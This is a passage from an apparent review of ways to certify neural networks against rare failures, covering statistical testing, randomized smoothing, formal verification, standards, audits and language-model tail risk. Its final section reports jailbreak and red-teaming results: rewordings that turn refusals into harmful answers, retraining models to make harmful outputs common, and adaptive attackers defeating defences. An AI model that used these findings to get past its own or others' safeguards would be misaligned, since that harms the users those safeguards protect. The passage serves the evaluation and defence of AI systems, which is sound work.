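Since gRoMA averages one result per image, n is the number of labelled images. A laboratory that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to process all n, even if it perturbed each image only once.

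At such low rates, failure-free counting needs far fewer trials. The same laboratory could run the required 4.6 billion or so in under 80 minutes. However, each trial requires a new photograph of a pedestrian. Making 46 million perturbed copies of each of 100 photographs would also give 4.6 billion trials, but the results would apply only to those 100 photographs.

The remaining option is to trust the normal curve. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a limit six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores usually lies a little over three above it. The agreement with Exact Count does not justify trusting the curve that far out, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times the rate in question. As with the springs from the faulty furnace, the sample can also miss the failures. If one perturbation in 100,000 hid the pedestrian from the network,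 1,000 copies would include no such case 99% of the time, but the true failure rate would be at least 10,000 times 10⁻⁹.

If the scores fail the normality test, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the perturbations until the scores pass, for example by replacing whole words instead of letters. The calculation is then valid for word replacements, but it doesn't cover the typing errors that users will still make. They also suggest testing every possible input, which worked for letter replacements but is infeasible for images.

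The paper gives no network, sample size or result for the brake, and Levy and Perl leave a full trial on a real system to future work. They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which would lead to a false certificate.

The scheme would work without the normal curve for much looser limits on the failure rate. Suppose the authority allows one failure per 1,000 perturbed images. A tester could draw about 4,600 fresh images from the application domain, perturb each one once, and certify the network at 99% confidence if none fails. The tester would not need the network's weights or scores, but someone would have to collect the images and decide how strong and how frequent the perturbations are in real use.

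### Covering every perturbation up to a certain size

None of this protects against an attacker who searches for the one harmful perturbation in a billion. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analyzed rigorously in 2019, offers that protection by changing how the classifier reaches its answer. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer.

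Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, no perturbation smaller than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, such as 2.33 for p = 0.99. The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

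An attacker who perturbs the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so a network that was nearly always right in the old cloud cannot be wrong in most of the new one unless the shift is large. In the worst case, all the copies the network gets wrong lie beyond a flat boundary, directly in the path of the shift. Even then, a shift of length r lowers the winning answer's share only from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. The share stays above one half as long as r is smaller than the radius. The argument depends only on the shape of the noise, which the tester chose, so it works for any network and covers every perturbation within the radius, including those from unknown attacks.

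Sampling is needed only to estimate p, using the same formula as any failure-free test. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, and the tester accepts a 0.1% risk of error, p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ. The radius grows very slowly with the number of copies, and reaching 6σ would take about seven billion copies that all get the same answer.

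A certificate of this kind covers only small changes. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the radius of 3.8σ is 0.95. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spread a change of that size evenly could alter each value by only 0.6 of a brightness level. A printed coat that changed just 1,000 of the values by half the scale would produce a change of size nearly 16, far outside the radius. A larger σ extends the radius, but the network has to recognise the pedestrian through the noise, which at σ = 0.25 already shifts a typical pixel value by around 64 of the 256 levels. Increasing σ therefore usually leads to more mistakes on ordinary images.

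The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to the network inside it. A maker that certified the vote but sold the network without it to save computing time would be selling an uncertified product. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, voting on every image from a camera that takes 30 images a second would require 30,000 runs of the network every second.

Each radius applies to one image. To make a claim about an application domain, a tester would have to draw labelled images from that domain at random and count how many the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least the required size.

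### Testing against named attacks

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) aim from the start for a claim about how the network, as sold, performs on the whole population of images. They define a network's adversarial risk as the probability that it classifies a random image correctly but misclassifies it after a particular attack. The attack can change each image by at most a fixed amount, called its budget. The attacker can choose other settings, such as the number of steps, and the authors judge the network by its highest adversarial risk across a finite list of combinations of these settings.

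The test starts by assuming that the risk is above a limit α and certifies the network only if the results make this implausible. A network whose risk is above α should pass with a probability of at most ζ. The experiments set α to 10% and ζ to 5%, and used 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under the paper's formula, a network is certified if it fails under the worst settings on at most about 80 of these images.

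Running an attack under every combination of settings is slow, so PROSAC uses a search algorithm to look for the worst combination. Because the search might miss it, the 5% guarantee holds only with a stricter threshold. Feng and colleagues give the size of this correction only up to unspecified constants, so a cautious assessor with a short list of settings should try them all.

The experiments covered four attacks. PGDAttack and MomentumAttack use the network's weights to calculate which changes would do the most harm, while GenAttack and BanditAttack only send the network altered images and observe its output. The attacks that used the weights did more damage, even with smaller budgets. Larger networks resisted attacks better than smaller ones, and vision transformers did better than ResNets, an older design. Networks trained on attacked images were also more resistant, but they were considerably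 less accurate on ordinary images.

A pass applies only to the attack tested, with one budget and one measure of perturbation size. Another algorithm may still find harmful changes within the same budget, and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Randomized smoothing rules out harmful changes within its certified radius, but only for the smoothed version of the classifier.

Like the usual measure of harm in fault injection, PROSAC's definition of risk favours inaccurate networks, because an image the network gets wrong before the attack never counts against it. A network that classifies about 70% of ordinary images correctly could pass with a risk just under 10% and classify only about 60% correctly under attack. A certificate should therefore also state the accuracy under attack.

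### Proof as an alternative

Formal verification can check every input in a region without sampling or modifying the classifier. A verification tool takes the network, a region of inputs (such as all images within a set distance of a photograph) and a property to prove (such as that the answer stays "pedestrian"). A common technique calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that inputs from the region could produce. If the right category has the highest score throughout the final range, the tool has proved the property. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take exponentially long. The tool ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

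Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because a verifier that gives false proofs is worse than none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. An assessor who relies on a verifier's proof must also trust the verifier's code. Rounding is a smaller problem. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the chip in the product rounds its numbers and may give a different answer very close to a decision boundary.

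Levy and Perl's claim that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is too pessimistic for some networks. One benchmark in the competition uses image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and its designers made it harder by removing the images that a basic method could already verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, though its inclusion does not mean any tool succeeded on it.

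A network's design matters as well as its size. For the vision transformer benchmark, the designers reduced the networks to fewer than 80,000 parameters and allowed changes of only one brightness level. An assessor could obtain proofs about these networks, but few people would want to use them because they classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the network in the gRoMA experiment.

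| Method | What a successful result establishes | Access needed | Main obstacle for large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoMA and gRoMA | An estimated failure rate under random perturbation, if the scores follow a normal curve | Scores | None, apart from running time |
| Randomized smoothing | No change within the radius alters the majority answer for one image, at a stated confidence level | Answers | Many runs for every decision |
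| PROSAC | A named attack defeats the network on less than a stated share of images, at a stated confidence level | Weights for some attacks, outputs for others | Cost of running the attack many times |
| Formal verification | No change within the region alters the answer for one image | Weights | Proofs may take too long |

Even a proof about one photograph doesn't show how the network will treat another. An assessor certifying a pedestrian detector for a city with any of these methods still needs a representative sample of that city's pedestrians.

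### An unfinished standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 is an overview, published as a technical report (ISO, 2021), that refers readers to established standards such as ISO 26262. Part 2 covers formal methods (ISO, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the most relevant to certification by sampling, but ISO's page lists it as still under development, with the vote on the draft closed. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025), and the British version, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), followed on 2 February 2026.

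The draft would improve on much current practice. It requires an organisation to document the domain of use and the perturbations expected there, justify its choice of test data, and test perturbations separately and in meaningful combinations. For rare failures, the tester estimates the probability that the network violates a robustness property and compares it with a critical probability fixed beforehand. The draft states that statistical methods of this kind are "not sound", meaning that they cannot give the guarantees of a formal proof.

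ISO specifies neither a confidence level nor a minimum sample size, and it counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A network that should fail is therefore more likely to pass a small test than a large one. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a network's true failure rate is 2%. The network has a 13% chance of showing no failures and passing if it is tested on 100 perturbed images, and an 82% chance if it is tested on ten. The FDA's draft advice for medical devices avoids this problem by asking makers to compare a confidence limit with the goal. Under the same rule in Part 3, ten images would be too few to show that a network meets the 1% threshold.

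## Audits that test a model on random samples from its application domain

Since 2019, the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and the machine learning institute of Johannes Kepler University Linz have been developing an audit that tests models on whole cases sampled from real use, instead of on altered versions of a few photographs. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder et al., 2021) presented the first version, which covered low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples.

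Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, give the reasoning behind it. A network that handles three or four inputs correctly may fail on another that lies among them, so nobody can infer from the training process how well it will work. They want certification to start from a property they call functional trustworthiness, which has three requirements:

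- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for somebody to draw random cases from it
- minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks
- a statistical test of the finished model on independent random cases from that domain

They wrote this to criticize the draft EU AI Act, which they thought required a lot of documentation but no testable level of quality.

### Defining the domain and the limit

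*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the current version of the audit with a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, which one type of machine makes at several sites in Austria. The domain definition describes where and how people use the system, then lists the technical conditions for an input, such as the size of the part and the resolution of the photograph. It also has to explain how to draw a case at random.

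Nobody can interpret an audit's result without knowing how the test sample was drawn. Suppose that 80% of the parts in the application domain are blue and 20% are red, and the system is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one. It will be about 80% accurate on a simple random sample but only 50% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

The limit on the model's failure rate depends on how much risk is acceptable. If 2% of parts have a scratch and customers accept one undetected scratched part in 5,000, the system may miss at most 1% of scratched parts, because 0.02 × 0.01 is 1 in 5,000. Nessler and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual risk analysis, in which engineers treat the likelihood of a failure as a given. Here, it is a target that the developers must train the model to meet.

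The system also needs a limit on false alarms, since it could catch every scratch by rejecting every part. A minimum overall accuracy would not be enough, because a system that accepted every part would be 98% accurate.

### Drawing the sample

The formula for failure-free tests requires the system to find all the scratched parts in a random sample of 299 scratched parts to show at 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of scratched parts. Since only 2% of parts have scratches, inspectors would have to examine about 15,000 parts to find that many. They cannot save work by examining only the parts the system rejected, because the scratched parts it missed are among those it accepted.

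This test would also reject many good systems. One that misses 0.5% of scratches, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A test that uses 2,000 scratched parts and allows up to 12 misses would pass the same system about 79% of the time, and a system exactly at the limit only 4% of the time. But inspectors would then have to examine 100,000 parts.

As with glucose monitors, a score that is too low to pass in a small sample can be high enough in a larger one. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which the required accuracy is 90%. At 95% confidence, 94 right answers out of 100 are not enough to pass, but 188 out of 200 are.

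Nessler and colleagues insist that testers draw the sample after training has finished and keep all information about it from the developers. It is safest for the assessor to pick serial numbers at random from the parts made after the maker hands over the final model. Inspectors who cannot see the system's answers should then label those parts. A maker that chose the parts itself might unintentionally leave out difficult ones, for example by discarding parts that its inspectors disagreed about.

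A system can meet the limit overall and still perform poorly on one group. If a fifth of the scratched parts are red, and the system misses 4% of those and none of the blue ones, it misses 0.8% overall, which is within the 1% limit. To show that it misses at most 1% on each colour, the assessor needs 299 scratched parts of each. For ten groups, the total is nearly 3,000.

### Stratified and clustered samples

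In stratified sampling, testers divide the domain into groups and draw cases at random within each. If they test equal numbers of red and blue parts, they can still calculate the overall miss rate by weighting each color's miss rate by its share of the domain, 0.8 for blue and 0.2 for red.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends asking an expert which characteristics may affect the model, such as region or type of user, and finding out each group's share of the domain before drawing the sample. The paper argues that this ensures adequate representation of small but critical groups. But if the sample follows those shares, a group that makes up 1% of the domain gets only three of 300 cases. Testers who care about that group have to sample it more heavily and then weight the results to correct for this.

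Machine learning developers often use "stratified sampling" to mean splitting an existing dataset so that the training and test sets contain the same proportions of, say, healthy and sick patients. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes this as the most common way to obtain a test set. The split preserves the proportions of the dataset, which may be quite different from those of the application domain.

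The same paper describes bootstrapping, in which developers repeatedly draw new test sets from their existing data and measure how much the result varies. This cannot show how the system handles kinds of cases missing from the data. It also underestimates uncertainty when the system makes no errors in the original test. If the system found all 299 scratches, it will find every scratch in every redrawn set too, so the estimated uncertainty will be zero.

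A simple random sample may be impractical if the machines are in many factories. In cluster sampling, inspectors visit a random selection of factories and test several parts at each. This saves travel, but parts from one factory share the same lighting and camera position, so they are not independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between parts from the same factory, 30 scratched parts from each of ten factories carry about as much information as 122 independent ones. To match 299 independent parts, inspectors would need 30 from each of 25 factories, or five from each of 72.

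Inspectors who visit too few factories can also miss a local problem. If the camera is crooked at one factory in 20, those who visit three will miss it 85% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to use one good test set for every product, although doing so would be cheaper. Fixed test sets help researchers compare methods, but once a certificate depends on one, nobody can rule out that information about it reaches the training process. Suppose a system misses five of the 299 scratches, and the maker learns which five and retrains the system until it finds them. The system will then find all 299 scratches in the same test, while its true miss rate may still be about 1.7%.

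Drawing a fresh sample for each attempt prevents this, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a bad version passes by luck, as they do with updates to medical devices. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss three ways to limit this total risk to, say, 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed risk of a lucky pass equally among the planned tests. With five tests, each version may have only a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the system must find 459 scratches in a row instead of 299.

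Fixed sequence testing allows each version the full 5% risk, but after one failure no later version can pass. The total risk stays at 5% because a bad version can only be approved if the first bad one in the sequence passes. But an unlucky failure blocks every later version, no matter how good it is. In the test with 299 scratches, a system that misses 0.5% of scratches would usually fail on its first attempt.

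The fallback procedure also divides the risk in advance, but when a version passes, its share is added to the next version's. With five equal shares of 1%, the first version has a 1% limit, and the second has a 2% limit if the first passes or 1% if it fails.

Lowering the allowed chance of a lucky pass requires relatively few extra cases. The assessor could give the first version half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on, which allows any number of updates. If the ninth version fails, the tenth is allowed only a 0.005% chance of a lucky pass, so it must find every scratch in a sample of 988. But even a system that misses only 0.5% of scratches would find all 988 less than 1% of the time. Allowing some misses would give it a fairer chance but require a much larger sample.

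### What the auditors found

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have applied the catalogue to several systems already in production. Schweighofer and colleagues report typical mistakes from these audits.

One problem was data leakage, in which information that should be unavailable to the model makes its test results look better. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training and test sets. Others had rescaled the data or selected features before separating the two sets. The white paper's best-known example is a pneumonia detector from published research. For the first version, its developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Images from the same patients ended up in both sets, so the model could recognise patients instead of pneumonia. Later versions kept each patient's images in one set, and the results got worse.

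Auditors also found vague or mistaken domain definitions. In one example, developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although customers were to use it across Europe. Some developers had used image filters to imitate operating conditions under which they had never collected photographs. More filtered images in the test would not have helped, because the filter itself might have been unrealistic.

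Developers also neglected bias. Their data underrepresented some groups, and they concentrated on cases where the model did well. In some audits, an analysis of unusual cases had pointed to a systematic weakness, but the developers ignored it because the overall score seemed good enough. After release, some developers had no way to detect changes in the inputs or in how the inputs related to the correct answers.

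These findings are a good reason to examine how a team worked as well as test its model. A leaked test set or a missing group can make a score meaningless, and nobody could tell from the score alone. Schweighofer and colleagues themselves call it an illusion that performance tests are enough to judge an AI system.

They do not report how many audits there were, how common each mistake was, or how certified systems performed later. TÜV Austria's *Position Paper EU AI ACT* (2023) claims that its procedure can already guarantee all three elements of functional trustworthiness, which seems too strong without such evidence. Outsiders also cannot repeat a full audit. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the catalogue is not public, so other auditors can use the published summary only as a reference. The certificate states that a system meets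 TÜV Austria's own requirements, and it is not part of an accredited scheme or the official assessment under the AI Act.

### The domain as a probability distribution

Testers working from a written domain definition have to work out how often each situation should appear. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes writing these frequencies down. The report develops an idea from *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Jürgen Grossmann, 2024).

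Its simplest example is a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The first tester's estimate depends heavily on only 100 dog images, so the 1,000 images are about as informative as 335 drawn at random. If the old test had contained no dogs, weighting could not have corrected the estimate.

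For automatic trains, the model has to describe tracks, signals, weather and traffic. Wiesbrock builds it in several steps:

1. List the things that can occur and divide their properties into classes, such as five classes of temperature.
2. Give each class a frequency, preferably from published statistics.
3. Describe how properties depend on each other, for example that high-speed lines have longer and straighter sections.
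4. Let an algorithm calculate how often each combination occurs.
5. Draw combinations at random and turn them into concrete tests, for example by replacing "fast" with 87 km/h.

The fourth step removes the need to estimate the frequency of each combination of conditions by hand. Four classes of wind, five of temperature and four of rain or snow already make 80 combinations. Suppose that it is cold 30% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If the algorithm treated these as independent, 7% of test scenes would have snow in warm weather. With the constraint that snow occurs only in cold weather, it finds frequencies that keep both totals: 10% cold with snow, 20% cold without snow, and 70% warm without snow.

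But the totals and a simple rule do not always determine how often the dangerous combinations occur. If 10% of scenes are dark and 10% are rainy, between 0% and 10% could be both. A detector that fails only in dark rain could therefore have a failure rate anywhere in that range, so an assessor would need data on how often darkness and rain occur together. Several frequencies in the railway example are assumed to be equal, which is acceptable for a demonstration but not for certification.

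Wiesbrock also provides formulas for the number of tests. One gives an interval around the measured failure rate, but the interval has zero width when no test fails. Taken literally, this would mean that ten successful tests prove a system never fails, so an assessor should use the formula for failure-free tests instead.

The limits on failure can also be far too strict to test. In one example, the system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks, whatever their skin colour. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300 million cases without a miss for each skin-colour group. Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation, but the result then also depends on how realistic the simulator is. The next planned step is a detailed trial on an AI system.

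### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The German research organisation Fraunhofer takes a broader approach in its AI assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The assessment starts with a profile of the system and its use, then covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area, the developers identify risks, set criteria, describe their measures and argue in an overall assessment that these measures meet the criteria. They must document any criterion that the system does not fully meet.

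This covers what auditors cannot learn from a random sample of metal parts, such as whether a worker can overrule the system or whether engineers could trace the cause of an error. It can also reveal conflicts between goals. For example, detailed records make a system easier to audit, but they may contain personal data or help an attacker.

A weakness of the Fraunhofer catalogue is that a well-written argument can make up for missing measurements. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) reports that the catalogue works well for organising assessments but requires a lot of documentation, and that technical tests can find problems with robustness and subgroups that a document review may miss. For the scratch detector, an assessor could use the catalogue's questions to decide what to examine and a random sample to check the miss rate.

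The two approaches also treat training data differently. Nessler and colleagues argue that rules requiring representative training data are at best futile, because developers may have good reasons to include extra examples of difficult cases, and only a test of the finished model can show whether this worked. Their argument is convincing when failure rates are high enough for a test to measure, but when the rates are lower, the training data are among the few other things an assessor can examine.

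### Domains that cannot be sampled or do not stay fixed

The main objection to functional trustworthiness is that many domains have no list of cases to sample from. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) notes that specifying the permitted inputs is often hard, although some inputs are obviously outside a domain, such as a cake recipe sent to a chatbot that fixes internet connections.

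Nessler and colleagues accept that nobody can write a realistic domain as a mathematical formula. They argue that a description in words is enough if it explains how one could gather random cases and informed people who did not develop the system would understand it the same way. Schweighofer and colleagues compare this to product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect.

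Small differences in wording can change whether a system passes, however. Suppose that one large plant makes a million parts a year and 100 workshops make 1,000 each, with scratches equally common everywhere. The system misses 0.5% of scratches at the plant and 5% at the workshops. If "a random case" means a random scratched part, the miss rate is 0.9% and the system meets the 1% limit. If it means a scratched part from a random site, the rate is almost 5% and the system fails. Before the test, the description has to specify which meaning applies.

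The reply works well for factories and clinics, where an assessor can sample real cases as they arrive. It is weaker where sampling is possible only in theory, as with all the streets a car might use over the next ten years. Nessler and colleagues say that a large effort is inevitable for many applications, and they allow artificial or dependent samples only with precise mathematical arguments for the particular case. This standard is reasonable, but it leaves many systems without a way to pass.

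Application domains also change. Nessler and colleagues describe the gap between training data and later use as an unsolved problem for certification, and their method is mainly for models that stay fixed after testing. Schweighofer and colleagues add monitoring, using the same bound that applies to software "proven in use", under which the error rate can rise by at most the share of inputs that differ. If 5% of scratched parts differ, a miss rate of 1% could rise to 6%.

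The bound assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it doesn't apply if customers begin to count fainter marks as scratches. The share is also hard to measure for photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues compress them with another neural network and test whether the resulting numbers have changed, but failing to detect a change does not prove that the share is small.

For the scratch detector, the maker could instead have inspectors check random parts every month. They might examine 1,500 parts and find 30 scratches. If the system's miss rate had risen to 5%, they would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one miss that month. If the rate had risen only to 2%, twice the limit, the chance would be 45%.

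Chatbots are harder to test this way because their users decide what to ask. Nessler and colleagues think an assessor could sample typical opening questions and test the answers. But a user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question until the chatbot gives the desired one, and the researchers acknowledge that tests on random questions cannot predict what answers such rephrasing will produce.

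## Language models: rare failures, deliberate attacks and recognition of tests

A scratch detector does one job, and its buyers roughly agree on what a scratch is, whereas a general-purpose language model drafts contracts, explains blood tests and edits code for a huge number of people who want different things from it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if one prompt in a million gets a harmful answer, a service that receives a million prompts a day will give one harmful answer a day on average. A service that receives a billion will give a thousand. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million random prompts without a harmful answer. They would first have to settle what a random prompt is and who decides whether an answer is harmful.

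### No agreed prompts and no agreed failures

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a language model's failure rate always depends on who is using it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks like those in the first test for every one like those in the second would get about 13% wrong answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 41%. The error rate of the system that recognised cats and dogs also depended on the mix of inputs, but its tester could look up how many of each animal live in Germany. Nobody publishes such figures for prompts. A company's own logs are the closest substitute, though they contain few examples of rare but important tasks.

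Zhao proposes narrowing the claim. For a customer-service chatbot, the claim might be that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about disputed bills end in a serious failure, at 95% confidence, for one company's customers and one version of the service. By the formula for failure-free tests, 119 conversations without a serious failure would support that claim. The version includes the instructions, documents and filters around the model, since changing any of these can change the answers. This approach works for a product with one purpose, but the underlying model's developer cannot write such a claim for every product that might use the model.

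Even for disputed bills, someone has to decide which conversations failed. Raters disagree about tone, and models used as judges tend to favour long answers and their own output. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than earlier models. They also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. Whether they are more reliable than the earlier models depends partly on whether a polite refusal counts as a failure.

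An assessor with millions of answers to check has to use a model as judge, and even a low error rate in the judge can greatly affect the results. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. The judge could have caused some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that never complied. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain a small part of the 74%.

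### Small changes of wording

Prompts that mean the same thing can get very different answers. Zhao reports that when Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points.

Refusals are just as sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues used another model to rephrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling quickly produced harmful answers from the worst rewordings, but it could not confirm the lowest estimates because 10,000 answers are too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

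Pai's sum for the failure rate of a network can take this into account. If P(d) is the share of users who want d, K(x | d) is the share of those users who phrase it as x, and e(x) is the probability that x gets a bad answer, then

failure rate = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x | d) · e(x).

Here e(x) can be any number between 0 and 1, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If one user in ten asked the xenophobia question in its worst wording and the rest used the original, about 1.9% of responses would be harmful, some 20,000 times the rate suggested by testing the original alone. Zhao points out that K has to come from evidence about how people actually write. Testing computer-generated paraphrases shows that a model is sensitive to wording, but not how often users choose the wordings that lead to harmful responses.

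### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several groups have tried to estimate failure rates without running millions of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small sample. For each prompt they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score,

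ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that among the worst prompts the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a p of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. From this forecast, a developer who saw no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts would learn that a large release will probably produce some.

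Extreme value theory gives general reasons to expect such a line, but it does not provide the kind of support that the extrapolation for sterile devices gets from knowledge of how gas kills spores. The forecasts for harmful chemistry and biology were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts understated the risk, which is the more dangerous error. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because this can be calculated without sampling. A smaller test with sampled answers gave much better forecasts.

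In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler problem whose true answer they could measure. They fed random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) to very small models and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536. An output with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" rates are imprecise for the rarest outputs.

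The best methods used importance sampling, as in the simulated cut-ins, and concentrated on inputs more likely to produce the rare token. Another method needs no examples of the failure. It splits the numbers inside the network into two parts for each run, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method is valid only if the two parts vary independently, and it did worse than importance sampling.

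In later work, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers to a single prompt, shifting the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the model's weights to make the rare event common. This works even if they have not seen the event beforehand. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on prompts that are likely to fail, and finds that the estimated failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

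The other route, splitting, treats a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive one-in-ten events, which requires testers to measure how close each run came to failure. They keep the closest tenth, generate variations of those runs, keep the closest tenth again, and so on, then multiply the shares kept to estimate the probability of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this with the numbers inside Wu and Hilton's small models. Its method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate, which is the kind of error an assessor would usually prefer.

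| Work | What varies | Range tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from 100 to 1,000 | Factor of 50 on average |
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Best methods clearly beat a constant guess, the simplest barely did |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Around 10⁻⁴ | Matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
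| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Prompts | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Standard error of about 1% of the estimate |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Factor of 16 or less in 95% of runs, on average, for events below 10⁻⁷ |

The results at 10⁻⁹ come from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and from events that a computer can check, such as whether a certain token appears. Nobody has verified an estimate that small for an event like an agent deleting a customer's database. Most of these methods also need the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) works without them by splitting on prompts. It estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts consist of tokens picked by a geometric rule, not questions that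 people have asked, and the estimates changed substantially with a different rule. The paper describes its results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what users will see.

### Attackers who adapt

All these estimates are averages over prompts or answers that arise by chance. An attacker chooses the prompt, so the relevant number is the largest e(x) that the attacker can find, however rare that x is in ordinary use. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. If only one in a billion of them led to a harmful answer, an attacker would still have about 10⁴⁶¹ to choose from.

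Even an attacker with no skill can repeat a request. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average has a 95% chance of getting at least one in 30,000 tries. Jones and colleagues' forecasts could cover this case, but they assume that attackers keep drawing prompts from the same source and don't learn from what fails.

Developers often test defences on a fixed collection of attacks, with results that look good. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares such a test with one in which the attacker adapts to the defence. The table shows the share of 300 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded on one model.

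| | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Strongest defence tested | 9.7% | 45.0% |

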